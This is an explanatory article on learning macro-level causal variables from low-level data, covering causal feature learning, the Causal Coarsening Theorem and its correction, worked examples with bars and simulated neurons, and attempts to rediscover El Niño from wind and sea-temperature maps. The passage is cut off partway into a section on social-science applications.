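# Discovering macro-level causal variables from low-level data

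## What is a macro-level causal variable, and why must it be discovered?

A causal model is a mathematical description of which quantities in a system influence which others. Researchers use causal models to predict what will happen if someone acts on the system, say by prescribing a drug or cutting a tax, and to distinguish influence from correlation. The variables in these models are mostly coarse quantities, such as temperature, blood pressure or unemployment. Instruments often record much finer data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Research on macro-level causal variables is about how to get from the fine measurements to the coarse quantities when nobody has named the coarse quantities in advance. It draws on machine learning, statistics, physics and the philosophy of science.

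Turning up the heating in a room is enough to control the air pressure on its walls, without controlling the velocity of every air particle. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, put the number of particles at roughly 10²³. The velocity of one particle is a micro-variable, a low-level measured quantity. A microstate is a complete list of values, one for every micro-variable. Temperature is a macro-variable, a function that assigns a value to each microstate and assigns the same value to a great many different microstates.

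A macro-variable partitions the microstates, which means it divides them all into cells that do not overlap. Temperature in whole degrees, for example, puts every microstate at 20 °C in one cell and every microstate at 21 °C in another. Partition A is coarser than partition B, and B is finer than A, if every cell of A is a union of cells of B. A gauge with only two readings, "below zero" and "zero or above", gives a coarser partition than a thermometer marked in whole degrees. In many pairs of partitions, neither is coarser than the other. Sorting the air in a room by whether most of its particles are in the left half is neither coarser nor finer than sorting it by temperature, because microstates at the same temperature can fall in different cells and microstates at different temperatures can fall in the same cell.

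The search is hard because there are so many possible partitions. A black-and-white image of ten pixels has 1,024 microstates. These can be split into two groups in about 2¹⁰²³ ways, a number with more than 300 digits, and nearly all of the resulting two-valued variables are useless.

### Causal graphs start from variables that someone chose

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct influences as arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected; the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter; how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether there is meat on the grill. An intervention sets one variable, overriding its usual causes and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. With the knob on high, someone might pour in kerosene and light it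 so that the flame burns low, written do(Flame = low) in standard notation. The meat then comes out rare while the gas level stays high. Someone who only saw a low flame could infer that the gas was probably low, but the person who set the flame could not, because the gas level no longer determines the flame.

Observing a variable and intervening on it also give different results when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither causes the other. In an example from Simoes and colleagues, the confounder is the strain of mouse. Laboratory strains are heavier than strains derived from wild mice and carry different mutations, so a mutation common among the wild-derived mice will correlate with low body mass even if it has no effect on weight.

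Most work on causality assumes that the causal variables are given, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. For example, a causal model of a grill starts after someone has chosen to describe it as a knob, a flame and a piece of meat rather than as 10²⁵ molecules. The assumption is reasonable for a questionnaire, where each column of the data already has a meaning. It fails for images, sequences and other raw measurements, where finding the variables is itself a central part of the scientific work (*From Observation to Insight*, 2026).

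### Constitution is not causation

It is a mistake to repair the graph by adding the micro-variables to it, with arrows from the particles to the temperature or from the pixels to the face. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) argue that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, and do not cause them. Their test is whether the two can be manipulated independently. If one thing causes another, it must be possible, at least to some extent, to change either while leaving the other alone. The kerosene changes the flame with the knob untouched, but nobody can change whether a picture shows a green light without changing the pixels.

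The same test explains why, as Chalupka and colleagues remark, x and 2x cannot be two distinct causal variables. Suppose a graph contained a room's temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit as separate variables. The two correlate perfectly, so a search procedure would look for an arrow between them or a confounder behind them. But an arrow would imply that someone could hold the Fahrenheit value at 50 while setting the Celsius value to 20, which is impossible because 20 °C is 68 °F. The two scales partition the microstates into the same cells, so they are one macro-variable with two sets of labels. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, states more generally that the effect of one variable on another is undefined when the two are logically related, and that the standard framework has no procedure for checking that a set of variables is free of such relations.

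Two macro-variables can share the same micro-variables. For example, the average brightness of an image and the presence of a certain shape in it are both functions of the same pixels, and Chalupka and colleagues allow both in one causal model. An intervention on brightness must then change the pixels without changing the shape. Sometimes this is impossible, and ordinary experiments have the same limit.

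Philosophers of science disagree about how far interventions can cross levels. On one account of mechanisms, a part is relevant to a whole if ideally intervening on the part changes the whole and ideally intervening on the whole changes the part. Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that such interventions are impossible because an ideal intervention requires that the part and the whole can be changed separately. The blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that something must be wrong with the objection, since scientists perform such manipulations all the time. This dispute is about how to establish constitution by experiment and doesn't challenge the distinction between constitution and causation.

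Because microstates make up a macro-variable, anyone who sets the macro-variable must pick a microstate that realises the chosen value, and there are usually many. If these microstates differ in their effects, the intervention is ambiguous. Dong's example is total cholesterol, the sum of low-density and high-density lipoprotein (LDL and HDL). LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. Suppose a trial uses diet to hold one group's total at a high level and another's at a medium level, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. Dong denies that this result has a causal reading, even with no confounding or random error, because a medium total can consist of medium amounts of both or of much LDL and little HDL.

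In the slides *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt, Chalupka and Perona describe total cholesterol as over-aggregated because one cell of the partition contains states with different effects on the heart. They add that merging LDL and HDL would be harmless if both had the same effect. This suggests that a variable should merge states with the same effect and separate states with different effects. Causal feature learning formalizes this rule as the causal partition.

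### Building variables and inferring hidden ones

Two research programmes look for different kinds of causal variables in low-level data. For example, when someone drives a vehicle remotely using a video feed that shows a traffic light, "the light is green" could describe either the lamp in the street or a green patch in a certain place in the picture. If someone edits the feed to make the patch green, the driver sets off, but the lamp stays red and the crossing traffic is still a danger. If an engineer switches the lamp, the patch changes too, because the lamp causes the pixels that constitute the patch.

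Causal feature learning, the programme of Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, tries to find the patch by building a function of the measured data for a chosen effect, here the driver's behaviour. *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) describes the macro-variables as the coarsest grouping of the micro-level states that preserves the probabilities of the effects under intervention. The method does not need a list of candidate features, and *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) stresses that it needs no definition from experts in the field. The paper also acknowledges that the resulting variables may be barely coarser than the data, if at all. Whether a system has useful macro-variables is therefore an empirical question.

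Causal representation learning assumes that a small number of latent, or unmeasured, variables generated the data. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) writes this as X = g(S), where X is the observed data, perhaps a million pixel values, S is a short list of latent causal variables, and g is the mixing function, the unknown process that turns S into X. For the video feed, S might contain the state of the lamp, the position of the camera and the hour of the day, and g would be the optics. The aim is to recover the latent variables, the causal graph that connects them and the mechanism behind each arrow, from X alone or from X and some extra information.

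Many different accounts of the hidden variables may fit the same pictures. A quantity is identifiable if it nonetheless has the same value in every model under consideration that fits unlimited data. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives an example without hidden variables. Let Y equal b times X plus noise, and W equal c times Y plus noise, with b and c nonzero. Raising X by one unit then raises W by bc on average. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), however, two other graphs can produce exactly the same data, one in which Y causes both X and W and one in which the chain runs backwards from W to X. In both of those, intervening on X does nothing to W. More data would only give a more precise estimate of the distribution that all three graphs share, so identifying the effect takes a further assumption or an experiment.

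We can't expect complete agreement on latent variables, because a picture can't show whether a hidden temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit, or which of two hidden variables should be numbered first. Definitions such as the informal one in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) therefore require agreement only up to a stated set of unavoidable ambiguities. Much of the dispute in the field is about how large that set can be before the result stops being useful.

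The programmes can give the same answer. If each image is compatible with only one setting of the hidden variables, the state of the lamp is also a function of the pixels, and it will agree with the patch on ordinary footage. The two differ on the edited feed. The standards of success also differ. An experimenter can check a constructed variable by manipulating the data and watching the effect. An inferred variable is correct if it matches something that nobody measured, which is much harder to check outside simulations.

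Some authors keep the two tasks strictly separate. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) builds high-level variables out of low-level ones and disclaims any attempt to disentangle hidden causes. By contrast, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) report in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that when the measured variables obey a causal graph of low rank (roughly, one whose many connections pass through a few channels), the data induce latent variables that also form a valid coarse description of the measured system. If this result holds beyond their setting, it may partly close the gap between the programmes.

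### Three meanings of "the right variable"

A claim that a method has found the right variable can mean that the variable predicts a target. The information bottleneck, a standard technique from outside causal research, compresses data as far as possible while keeping their information about a target. Applied to the mouse genes, it would keep any mutation that indicates the animal's strain, because strain is correlated with body mass.

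It can also mean that the variable supports intervention. Simoes and colleagues changed the technique to preserve causal control over the target instead of predictive information, so it drops a mutation that only marks the strain. The predictive summary is still the right one for a breeder who wants to guess a mouse's weight, but a geneticist who wants to change the weight should use the causal one.

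It can also mean that the variable is the one people use. Total cholesterol is such a variable, despite its faults as a cause of heart disease. People choose variables for many reasons, some of which have little to do with causal structure. Rice (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, defends choices based on the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques, under the label "tyranny of availability". On that view, a familiar variable may be in use because an instrument for measuring it happened to exist.

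Even one of these meanings may fit more than one set of variables. For example, suppose the temperature inside an unheated shed equals the outdoor temperature plus a little warmth from whoever is inside. A model of the outdoor and indoor temperatures has an arrow from the first to the second, while a model of the outdoor temperature and the difference between the two has no arrow, even though either pair of numbers can be computed from the other. The philosophical article *Green and grue causal variables* starts from a less trivial result of this kind by Peter Spirtes, which suggests that there is no "correct" set of causal variables, and examines whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could favor one set over another.

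The three meanings matter for values because people state their goals in the variables they use, such as whether a child is healthy, whether a friend is alive, or whether someone kept a promise. An agent that models the world in microstates has no variable for any of these. To keep a child healthy, it needs a function from microstates to health, and it needs to know how its actions would change the value of that function. A variable that merely predicts health would be a dangerous substitute, because the agent could change it without making the child healthier. For example, cooling a thermometer lowers its reading but doesn't treat a fever.

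The same problem arises in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Dalcy's *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* discusses an algorithm that detects agents in a system by intervening on the variables of its causal graph and checking which behave like decisions and which like goals. The algorithm correctly finds two agents in a small learning program, but it is given a graph whose variables already correspond to decisions and goals, rather than the program's entire record of computation. An agent that replaces its model of the world with a finer one has a similar problem with its existing goals, called an "ontological crisis".

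Promises are probably a harder case than health. People make them by speaking, signing or nodding, and the microstates in which someone has kept a promise have no obvious physical feature in common. A method that groups microstates by their effect on a chosen quantity would put these states together only if that quantity already depended on whether the promise was kept, as the other person's trust does.

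## How does causal feature learning build variables from micro-level data?

Causal feature learning first uses passive data to learn a partition finer than the causal one, then uses a few experiments to find out which cells to merge. It needs the experiments because confounding prevents it from learning the causal partition from passive data alone.

### Two ways to group images

Chalupka and colleagues present the theory with images. Let I be an image, and let T be a behaviour that either occurs (T = 1) or doesn't (T = 0), such as a neuron firing shortly after an animal sees the image. Let H be a hidden variable that covers every common cause of the two. H influences both I and T, and I influences T, so the probability of a given image together with a given behaviour is

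P(T, I) = Σₕ P(T | I, H = h) P(I | H = h) P(H = h),

where the sum runs over the states h of the hidden variable. The theory assumes that the behaviour comes after the image and that the image contains no representation of it. This rules out the behaviour as a cause of anything in the picture.

Someone who merely comes across image i can infer something about H from it. The probability of the behaviour is then

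P(T | I = i) = Σₕ P(T | I = i, H = h) P(H = h | I = i).

An experimenter can instead perform the manipulation man(I = i), which sets the pixels to those of image i and leaves H as it was. This gives

P(T | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | I = i, H = h) P(H = h).

The formulas differ only in the last factor. When the experimenter chooses the image, it carries no information about H, so the hidden states keep their ordinary probabilities. Chalupka and colleagues write "man" for changes to the pixels and reserve "do" for interventions on macro-variables.

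The observational partition puts images i and j in the same cell if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j), an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction. The causal partition puts them in the same cell if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)). The macro-variable C, which Chalupka and colleagues call the visual cause of T, has one value for each cell of the causal partition.

### A worked example with bars

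Their running example uses black-and-white images in which a horizontal bar is a complete row of black pixels and a vertical bar is a complete column. The numbers here are invented for simplicity. H is a fair coin, and whenever it lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar. A separate fair coin decides whether there is a horizontal bar. The neuron responds to horizontal bars and to H, but not to vertical bars. For example, H could be the presence of a tree, whose trunk appears in the image and whose smell excites the neuron. The neuron fires with probability .1 on tails and .4 on heads if there is no horizontal bar, and .6 on tails and .9 on heads if there is one.

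| Image | P(T = 1) when observed | P(T = 1) when manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| No bar | .1 | .25 |
| Vertical bar only | .4 | .25 |
| Horizontal bar only | .6 | .75 |
| Both bars | .9 | .75 |

To calculate the right-hand column, suppose an experimenter shows the animal a vertical bar without looking at the coin. The neuron fires with probability .1 if the coin is tails and .4 if it is heads. Each happens half the time, so the average is .25. A picture with no bar gives the same average, and any picture with a horizontal bar gives .75, the average of .6 and .9. So observation yields four classes and intervention yields two, and the visual cause is the presence of a horizontal bar.

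The vertical bar is a spurious correlate, because the firing probability is .3 higher in ordinary data when a bar is present, but drawing one on the image doesn't change that probability. Chalupka and colleagues define the spurious correlate S as a variable that numbers the observational classes within each causal class. Together, C and S predict the behaviour as well as the whole image does, so P(T | I) = P(T | C, S). For a ten-by-ten image, this means two yes-or-no variables predict the behaviour as well as all hundred pixels. They also prove that no other variable with this property has lower entropy (roughly, takes less information to specify).

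The numbering within each causal class is arbitrary, however. S could instead be 1 for images with no bar or both bars, and 2 for images with exactly one bar. Combined with C, this version of S predicts just as well, but it no longer corresponds to the vertical bar. For C, only the names of the values can be changed.

S does not always absorb all of the confounding, either. Suppose the only possible images are a white screen and a black one. A fair coin toss sets the chance of a white screen, which is .8 on heads and .2 on tails. The behaviour has probability .1, plus .3 if the screen is white, plus .5 if the coin is heads. In ordinary data the behaviour follows 80% of white screens and 20% of black ones, but when an experimenter sets the screen the figures are 65% and 35%. Both partitions have the same two cells, so S has nothing to distinguish, yet the correlation is twice as large as the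 effect. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge this kind of case. Even when passive data give the right variable, researchers need an experiment to measure how strong its effect is.

### How the Causal Coarsening Theorem saves experiments

Every observational class in the table lies wholly inside one causal class, so the causal partition is coarser than the observational one. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the framework's main result, this is true of almost all systems of a certain kind. A ten-by-ten black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. If the theorem applies, an experimenter can test one image from each observational class, showing it often enough to estimate a probability, and apply the result to the whole class, so the bars require only four images.

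In its last step, the algorithm trains a neural network on the images with their new causal labels to predict P(T | man(I = i)) for images outside the data. The algorithm takes the observational probabilities P(T | I = i) as input. In practice, another learning method has to estimate them, since most images occur at most once.

The procedure fails for certain probabilities. Suppose the neuron's probabilities of .4 and .6 are both .5 instead. Observation now gives only three classes, with probabilities .1, .5 and .9. Intervention still gives two, with probabilities .3 for images without a horizontal bar and .7 for images with one. The middle observational class overlaps both causal classes because it contains images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar. An experimenter who tests an image with only a vertical bar from this class will measure .3 and then mislabel every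 image with only a horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues construct a similar exception, and another in which the observational partition is coarser than the causal one.

By the theorem, such exceptions have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible probabilities. In the bars example, the firing probabilities for a vertical bar alone and a horizontal bar alone can be plotted as the coordinates of a point in the unit square. The two classes merge only if these probabilities are equal, which places the point on the square's diagonal, a line with no area.

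The general proof extends this reasoning to more dimensions. Two images with different effects give the same prediction of T only if the probabilities of the hidden states satisfy a polynomial equation. If that equation fails at even one point, it can hold only on a set of measure zero. Such a point is easy to find if both images can occur in every hidden state. Since the images' average effects differ, their effects must differ in at least one hidden state. When H is in that state with certainty, there is no confounding, so observation agrees with manipulation and the two images give different predictions of T. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the union of these sets over all pairs also has measure zero. Integrating over the remaining probabilities extends the result to the whole space.

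Chalupka and colleagues first stated the theorem incorrectly. Their version considered all systems with a given observational partition. Two images that this partition groups together give the same prediction of T, either because they have the same effect and the same relation to H, or because they differ in both respects and the differences cancel. Among all systems in which the two predictions agree, those with equal effects have measure zero. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, thanks Jiji Zhang for pointing to an error and gives a corrected theorem. It holds fixed the causal partition and a "confounding partition", which groups two images if they are equally probable in each hidden state. Among systems that share these two partitions, the causal partition is the same as the observational one or coarser, except on a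 set of measure zero.

### How reassuring is "measure zero"?

The correction shows how much the result depends on what one holds fixed. If someone drew the firing probability for every image at random, no two images would have exactly the same effect, and there would be no macro-variables. So the argument for treating the case of .5 and .5 as a coincidence would also apply to the horizontal bar. Chalupka concedes that macro-variables are themselves measure-zero events in a sense, but replies that the theory starts by assuming that nature contains them. All images with a horizontal bar have the same effect because the neuron responds to horizontal bars, whereas nothing explains why the two probabilities in the other case should both be .5. This reply is reasonable for a system whose mechanism is roughly known, but it means that the theorem can't be evidence that a new system has macro-variables.

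Near misses are a more practical worry because they don't have measure zero. It takes roughly 5,000 observations of each class to tell a probability of .49 from one of .51 with reasonable confidence. About 4% of the square lies within .02 of the diagonal. If ten classes have probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance that at least two of them are within .02 of each other is about 86%, although not every such pair straddles a causal boundary. Testing several images from each class gives some protection with little extra work. In the example with .5 and .5, five images drawn at random from the middle class would all have the same kind of bar only one time in sixteen.

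Some systems also produce exact cancellations by design. Chalupka and colleagues note a close connection between their theorem and faithfulness, a standard assumption in causal discovery which implies that causal influences do not exactly cancel out. A good thermostat violates this assumption because the heating offsets the cold outside, so the indoor temperature hardly correlates with the outdoor temperature despite being influenced by it. Such cancellations may be rare among all mathematically possible systems but still common among organisms and machines, many of which regulate themselves.

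### Learning to change the cause

If C is the cause, changing its value should change the behaviour. Chalupka and colleagues therefore train a "manipulator", a function that takes an image and a desired causal class and returns the most similar image in that class. Since a bar is a complete row of black pixels, an ideal manipulator could remove one by changing a single pixel. The search minimises a weighted sum of the distance from the original image and the gap between the desired effect and the effect the network predicts. After each round, an experimenter measures the true effects of the altered images and adds them to the training data, and the network trains again.

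The GRATING experiment tested this on simulated images, each with at most one horizontal bar, at most one vertical bar, and random noise in about 3% of the pixels. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. The manipulator failed almost 40% of the time in the first round and about 6% of the time by the twentieth. By then it had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while leaving vertical bars alone, even though vertical bars correlated strongly with the behaviour.

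The first-round failures occurred even though the network had already trained on the causal labels that the theorem supplied. A network can fit correct labels on every image in the data and still draw the boundary in the wrong place for images unlike them. Learning a variable that someone can use for control therefore takes more than one experiment per observational class. Chalupka and colleagues liken the procedure to training a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool it. They also ran it on handwritten digits with human judges, a less artificial test than GRATING, where they had written the causal rule themselves.

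### When the effect is also micro-level

The method so far needs someone to specify the behaviour T, but a neuroscientist who records from many neurons may not know which features of the recording matter. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* replaces T with J, a second set of micro-level measurements, and looks for both macro-variables together. Images i₁ and i₂ belong to the same class if P(j | man(i₁)) = P(j | man(i₂)) for every recording j. Recordings j₁ and j₂ belong to the same class if P(j₁ | man(i)) = P(j₂ | man(i)) for every image i. These classes make up the fundamental causal partition. The fundamental cause C labels the image classes, and the fundamental effect E labels the recording classes. The paper proves that C and E are the coarsest pair of variables that preserves everything about how manipulating the image changes the probabilities of the recordings.

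The condition on recordings puts two recordings in different classes if one is twice as probable as the other after every image, even though they are equally good evidence about which image the animal saw. In a later version of the algorithm, Chalupka rescales the probabilities for each cluster of outputs to add up to 1 before comparing clusters, because clusters differ in size. The rescaling also removes constant-factor differences like the one between these two recordings.

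The algorithm starts from experimental data, a list of images that someone chose to show, each paired with the recording that followed.

1. Estimate how probable each recording is after each image. An image may occur only once in the data, so the estimate has to borrow from similar images. The results form a table with a row for each image and a column for each recording.
2. Cluster the rows, which groups images with similar effects, and cluster the columns, which groups recordings with similar causes. It is safe to start with too many clusters.
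3. Count how often each cluster of images goes with each cluster of recordings, and merge clusters that have nearly the same pattern. These counts pool many data points, so they smooth out errors from the first step. The paper merges clusters by a numerical threshold, but recommends doing it by hand in practice because there are so few.
4. Train a classifier on the merged labels so that it can assign new images and recordings to classes.

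With passive data, the same steps give the observational partitions instead. The experimenter then tests at least one image from each class and merges the classes with matching effects. The theorem that justifies this shortcut had the same error in the 2016 paper as in the original, and Chalupka restates it in corrected form.

Causal feature learning differs from ordinary clustering, which groups data points that look alike. Chalupka gives the example of points spread evenly over four separate squares, arranged so that the horizontal position doesn't help predict the vertical position. A clustering program would find four groups, but causal feature learning would find a single state on each axis because the horizontal position makes no difference to the vertical one.

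The algorithm also assumes that the probabilities change smoothly from one microstate to the next, while in the theory they jump at the boundary of each class. Chalupka accepts that this mismatch will probably cause mistakes near the boundaries.

### The simulated neurons

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* tests the algorithm on a simulated population of 100 neurons. An image with a horizontal bar makes half of the neurons produce a single joint pulse, with probability .8. An image with a vertical bar makes the same half fire in a 30-hertz rhythm, also with probability .8. The two mechanisms are independent, which gives these probabilities for the responsive half:

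| Image | Neither | Pulse only | Rhythm only | Pulse and rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal bar | .2 | .8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical bar | .2 | 0 | .8 | 0 |
| Both bars | .04 | .16 | .16 | .64 |

The other half of the population does not respond to the images, but half the time it has a conspicuous rhythm of its own. The experimenters generated 10,000 images, 2,500 of each kind, adding noise and varying the positions of the bars. They also shuffled the order of the neurons, which made the recordings almost impossible to tell apart by eye.

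The algorithm found four classes of image and four classes of recording, and its probability table was very close to the true one. It did not split the recordings by the irrelevant rhythm, as ordinary clustering would have done, which is good evidence that the method can ignore prominent structure unrelated to the cause. The test was easy in other ways. The experimenters could balance the four kinds of image only because they already knew the true classes, and the simulation had no confounder, so the algorithm did not have to separate causes from spurious correlates.

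Chalupka adds a simulation with a confounder, climate. Red hues raise the electrical conductance of people's skin. A warm climate raises it too, and makes warm hues more common in people's surroundings. On a colour wheel of 360 degrees with red at 0, passive data separate four ranges of 90 degrees each, in which the probabilities of above-average conductance are 1, 1/3, 0 and 4/5. He then simulated an experiment with 25 trials at one hue from each range, and conductance was above average in 22, 1, 6 and 23 trials respectively. Merging similar results correctly leaves two classes, the reds on either side of 0 degrees and everything else. However, the two results for "everything else" were 1 in 25 and 6 in 25, although the true probability was .1 for both, so a stricter threshold for merging would have kept a boundary that makes no causal difference.

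### Subsidiary variables

The fundamental cause of the neurons' activity has four values, but a scientist would more naturally describe two mechanisms, one from horizontal bars to pulses and one from vertical bars to rhythms. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* calls these pairs subsidiary causes and effects. In each pair, the cause is a coarser version of C and the effect is a coarser version of E. Two microstates must give the same probabilities for the effect if and only if they share a value of the cause.

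"Horizontal bar" is a well-defined cause of "pulse" because the probability of a pulse is .8 with a horizontal bar and 0 without one, whatever else is in the image. "Vertical bar" is an ill-defined cause of "pulse" because an image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0 or .8, depending on whether it also has a horizontal bar. The effect of total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way. Whether a variable is a well-defined cause therefore depends on which effect is being considered.

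Two subsidiary causes do not interact if the probability of their joint effects is the product of the separate probabilities. For an image with both bars, the probability of a pulse together with a rhythm is .8 × .8 = .64, so the bars also pass this test. According to the paper, almost all systems have no subsidiary causes, and finding some that do not interact is a strong sign of independent physical mechanisms. The algorithm that looks for them tries every coarsening of E. This is practical for four values, which allow 15 partitions, but ten values allow 115,975.

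### Continuous variables and missing experiments

The theory assumes that macro-variables have a manageable number of discrete values. Temperature is continuous, so its partition has infinitely many cells, and Chalupka knew of no version of the coarsening theorem for infinite partitions. He also doubts whether temperature strictly passes the causal test. An air conditioner responds to the particles near its sensor, so someone could change whether it switches on while keeping the average energy of the room's particles constant. Either temperature is not a causal macro-variable for the air conditioner, or the definition needs a way to neglect extremely improbable microstates.

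Experiments are also impossible in many systems. Nobody can set the winds over the Pacific, so when the same researchers looked for El Niño in climate data, they could learn only observational partitions, which are hypotheses about the causes. Chalupka suggests a way to go further without intervening. A program would go through every coarsening of the observational partitions, use a classifier to predict from the joint probabilities whether each pair of variables is causally linked or merely confounded, and keep the coarsest pair classified as cause and effect. He had not tested the combined procedure, but he trained a classifier of this kind on simulated data from six possible causal structures. It was wrong about a quarter of the time when the variables had two values, and in only 85 of 10,000 cases when they had ten. These results depend on an assumption about how probabilities are distributed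 in nature, since the joint distribution of two variables alone cannot in general reveal the causal structure. The search is also slowest when there are many classes, which is when the classifier works best.

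## Has causal feature learning found variables that scientists already use?

The best evidence that causal feature learning has found variables scientists already use concerns El Niño and La Niña. In most years, winds along the Pacific equator blow from the east and push warm surface water towards Indonesia, while cold water rises off the coast of South America. During El Niño, which occurs every three to seven years, the winds weaken, less cold water rises and the eastern Pacific warms. La Niña is the opposite phase, with unusually cold water in the east. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration defines both by the temperature of the Niño 3.4 region, a rectangle of ocean on the equator. El Niño conditions hold when the three-month average there is more than 0.5 °C above normal, and La Niña conditions when it is more than 0.5 °C below.

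*Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* reports a search for these states in maps of wind and sea temperature, without the dates of past El Niños. Chalupka reasons that if El Niño is a real large-scale phenomenon and not just a convention, an unsupervised method must be able to find it in the relation between winds and temperatures.

### The search for El Niño

The data cover 1979 to 2014 and the band of ocean within 10 degrees of the equator, from 140° E to 80° W. They come from a reanalysis, which fits a climate model to all available measurements to fill in the gaps. The researchers took the west-to-east wind near the surface and the sea surface temperature on a grid of 9 by 55 points, and smoothed both with a running weekly average. They paired each of the resulting 13,140 wind maps with the temperature map for the same week, then looked for four states of each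 variable.

The earlier algorithm had to estimate how probable each temperature map was after each wind map, which is difficult when a map contains 495 numbers. The study used a revised version that avoids this:

1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map.
2. Cluster the wind maps by the network's predictions, so that winds with similar predicted temperatures share a state.
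3. For each temperature map, measure the distance to its nearest neighbours among the maps that occurred with each wind state. A short distance means that such temperatures are common with that wind.
4. Cluster the temperature maps by these distances.

The shortcut loses some information. If one wind pattern always occurs with water at 27 °C and another occurs equally often with water at 25 °C and 29 °C, the average temperature is the same, so step 2 groups them together even though their effects may differ.

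The researchers called two of the four temperature states El Niño and La Niña. The El Niño state had a tongue of warm water reaching west from the Americas, and the La Niña state had a cold tongue in the same place. The other two states were milder, with warm or cold water near the American coast. The El Niño state occurred only with the wind state that had an unusually strong westerly component in the western Pacific. Climate scientists already associate such winds with the causes of El Niño.

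To score the match, the researchers compared the Niño 3.4 temperature on each map with the average for the same week of the year. They called a difference of 0.5 °C mild and one of 1.5 °C strong. The precision of a state is the share of its maps that pass the threshold in the right direction.

| State | Mild precision | Strong precision |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño | about .75 | about .25 |
| La Niña | about .85 | about .5 |

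One of these figures conflicts with the study's text, which Chalupka's thesis repeats. According to the text, more than half of the maps in each state pass the strong threshold, but the value given with the formal definition is only about a quarter for El Niño. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the same passage claims high precision only for mild events. If it is right, the method found a state of warmer water that usually meets the ordinary standard for El Niño, but it did not isolate the strong events.

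Clustering the temperature maps alone did not find El Niño in the same data, and neither did clustering the winds and temperatures jointly. Both of these simpler methods group maps by overall similarity, so the clusters mostly reflect the patterns that vary most across the grid, whether or not those patterns are related to the link between wind and temperature.

### How much of the match came from the researchers' choices?

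The researchers chose the region, the grid, the weekly smoothing, the delay of zero and the number of states. They also chose to study wind and temperature, because climate experts already thought these winds drove sea temperature. Without knowing about El Niño, they would have had little reason to choose this strip of ocean, which contains the whole Niño 3.4 region, and pair it with this component of the wind.

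These choices made the problem much easier, but they can't explain the whole result, since the simpler methods failed on the same maps. The match therefore supports only the claim that, once experts have picked the right two sets of measurements, the relation between them can reveal a variable that a search for similar temperatures or similar weeks would miss.

The sample is also effectively smaller than its 13,140 maps. That number equals the days in 36 years of 365 days, so the maps are overlapping seven-day averages, one for each day, and neighbouring maps share six of their seven days. El Niños occur every three to seven years, so the whole period contains only about five to twelve of them.

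The precision score is also flawed because it is based only on the best state for each kind of event. Splitting a state in two can therefore never lower the score, and a method that gave every map its own state would score 100%. The score also leaves out the El Niño weeks that end up in other states. The researchers tried other numbers of states, from two to sixteen, but a good score means less as the number rises.

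Because the data are observational, the wind states are only candidate causes. The time of year affects both winds and temperatures, so it is a possible confounder. Warm water in the east also weakens the easterly winds, and because the wind and temperature maps show the same time, this effect is hard to separate from the winds' effect on the water. Chalupka suggests testing the states in climate simulations, where a modeller can set the winds.

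### Two more attempts with the same maps

In *Encoding Causal Macrovariables*, Höltgen applied a different method to the same maps. One neural network compresses each wind map into a few numbers and uses them to predict the temperature map. A second network compresses the temperature map and predicts the wind map. Each network also has to predict the other's compressed numbers. These numbers are continuous, so they can show how strong a pattern is as well as whether it is present.

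At every setting he tried, one of the temperature variables tracked a tongue of very warm water in the east and another tracked a warm area further west. Climate scientists distinguish two types of El Niño with roughly these patterns. It is encouraging that a different method also found El Niño, although it divided the phenomenon differently, and that both divisions match something in the scientific literature. But scientists have also used other regions and averaging periods to define El Niño, and having more definitions makes it easier for a method to match one of them.

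Höltgen then tested whether the wind variables caused the temperature variables and found no evidence of a direct link. He had not expected to find one, because El Niño lasts for months and the maps describe single weeks. The same mismatch in timescale applies to the original study.

Jammalamadaka, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-supervised Learning of Visual Causal Macrovariables*, extended Höltgen's method by letting an expert mark the important part of the image. They marked the Niño 3.4 region on every temperature map. One of the resulting variables detected El Niño with 100% precision, compared with at most 85% for the unsupervised version. But the marked region is the one that defines El Niño. They also counted a variable as present in the quarter of weeks when its value was highest, and El Niño as present when the region was more than 0.5 °C warmer than the average of the whole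 dataset. If at least a quarter of weeks were that warm, a variable equal to the region's temperature would also score 100%. The result shows that the network can use an expert's hint, which is useful, but it is not a rediscovery of El Niño.

### Job training and newspapers

Social scientists often want to know the effect of categories such as race, which consist of many lower-level features. In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) note that it is an open question whether such categories can be built as macro-variables that preserve the causal profile of those features. They applied causal feature learning to several datasets.

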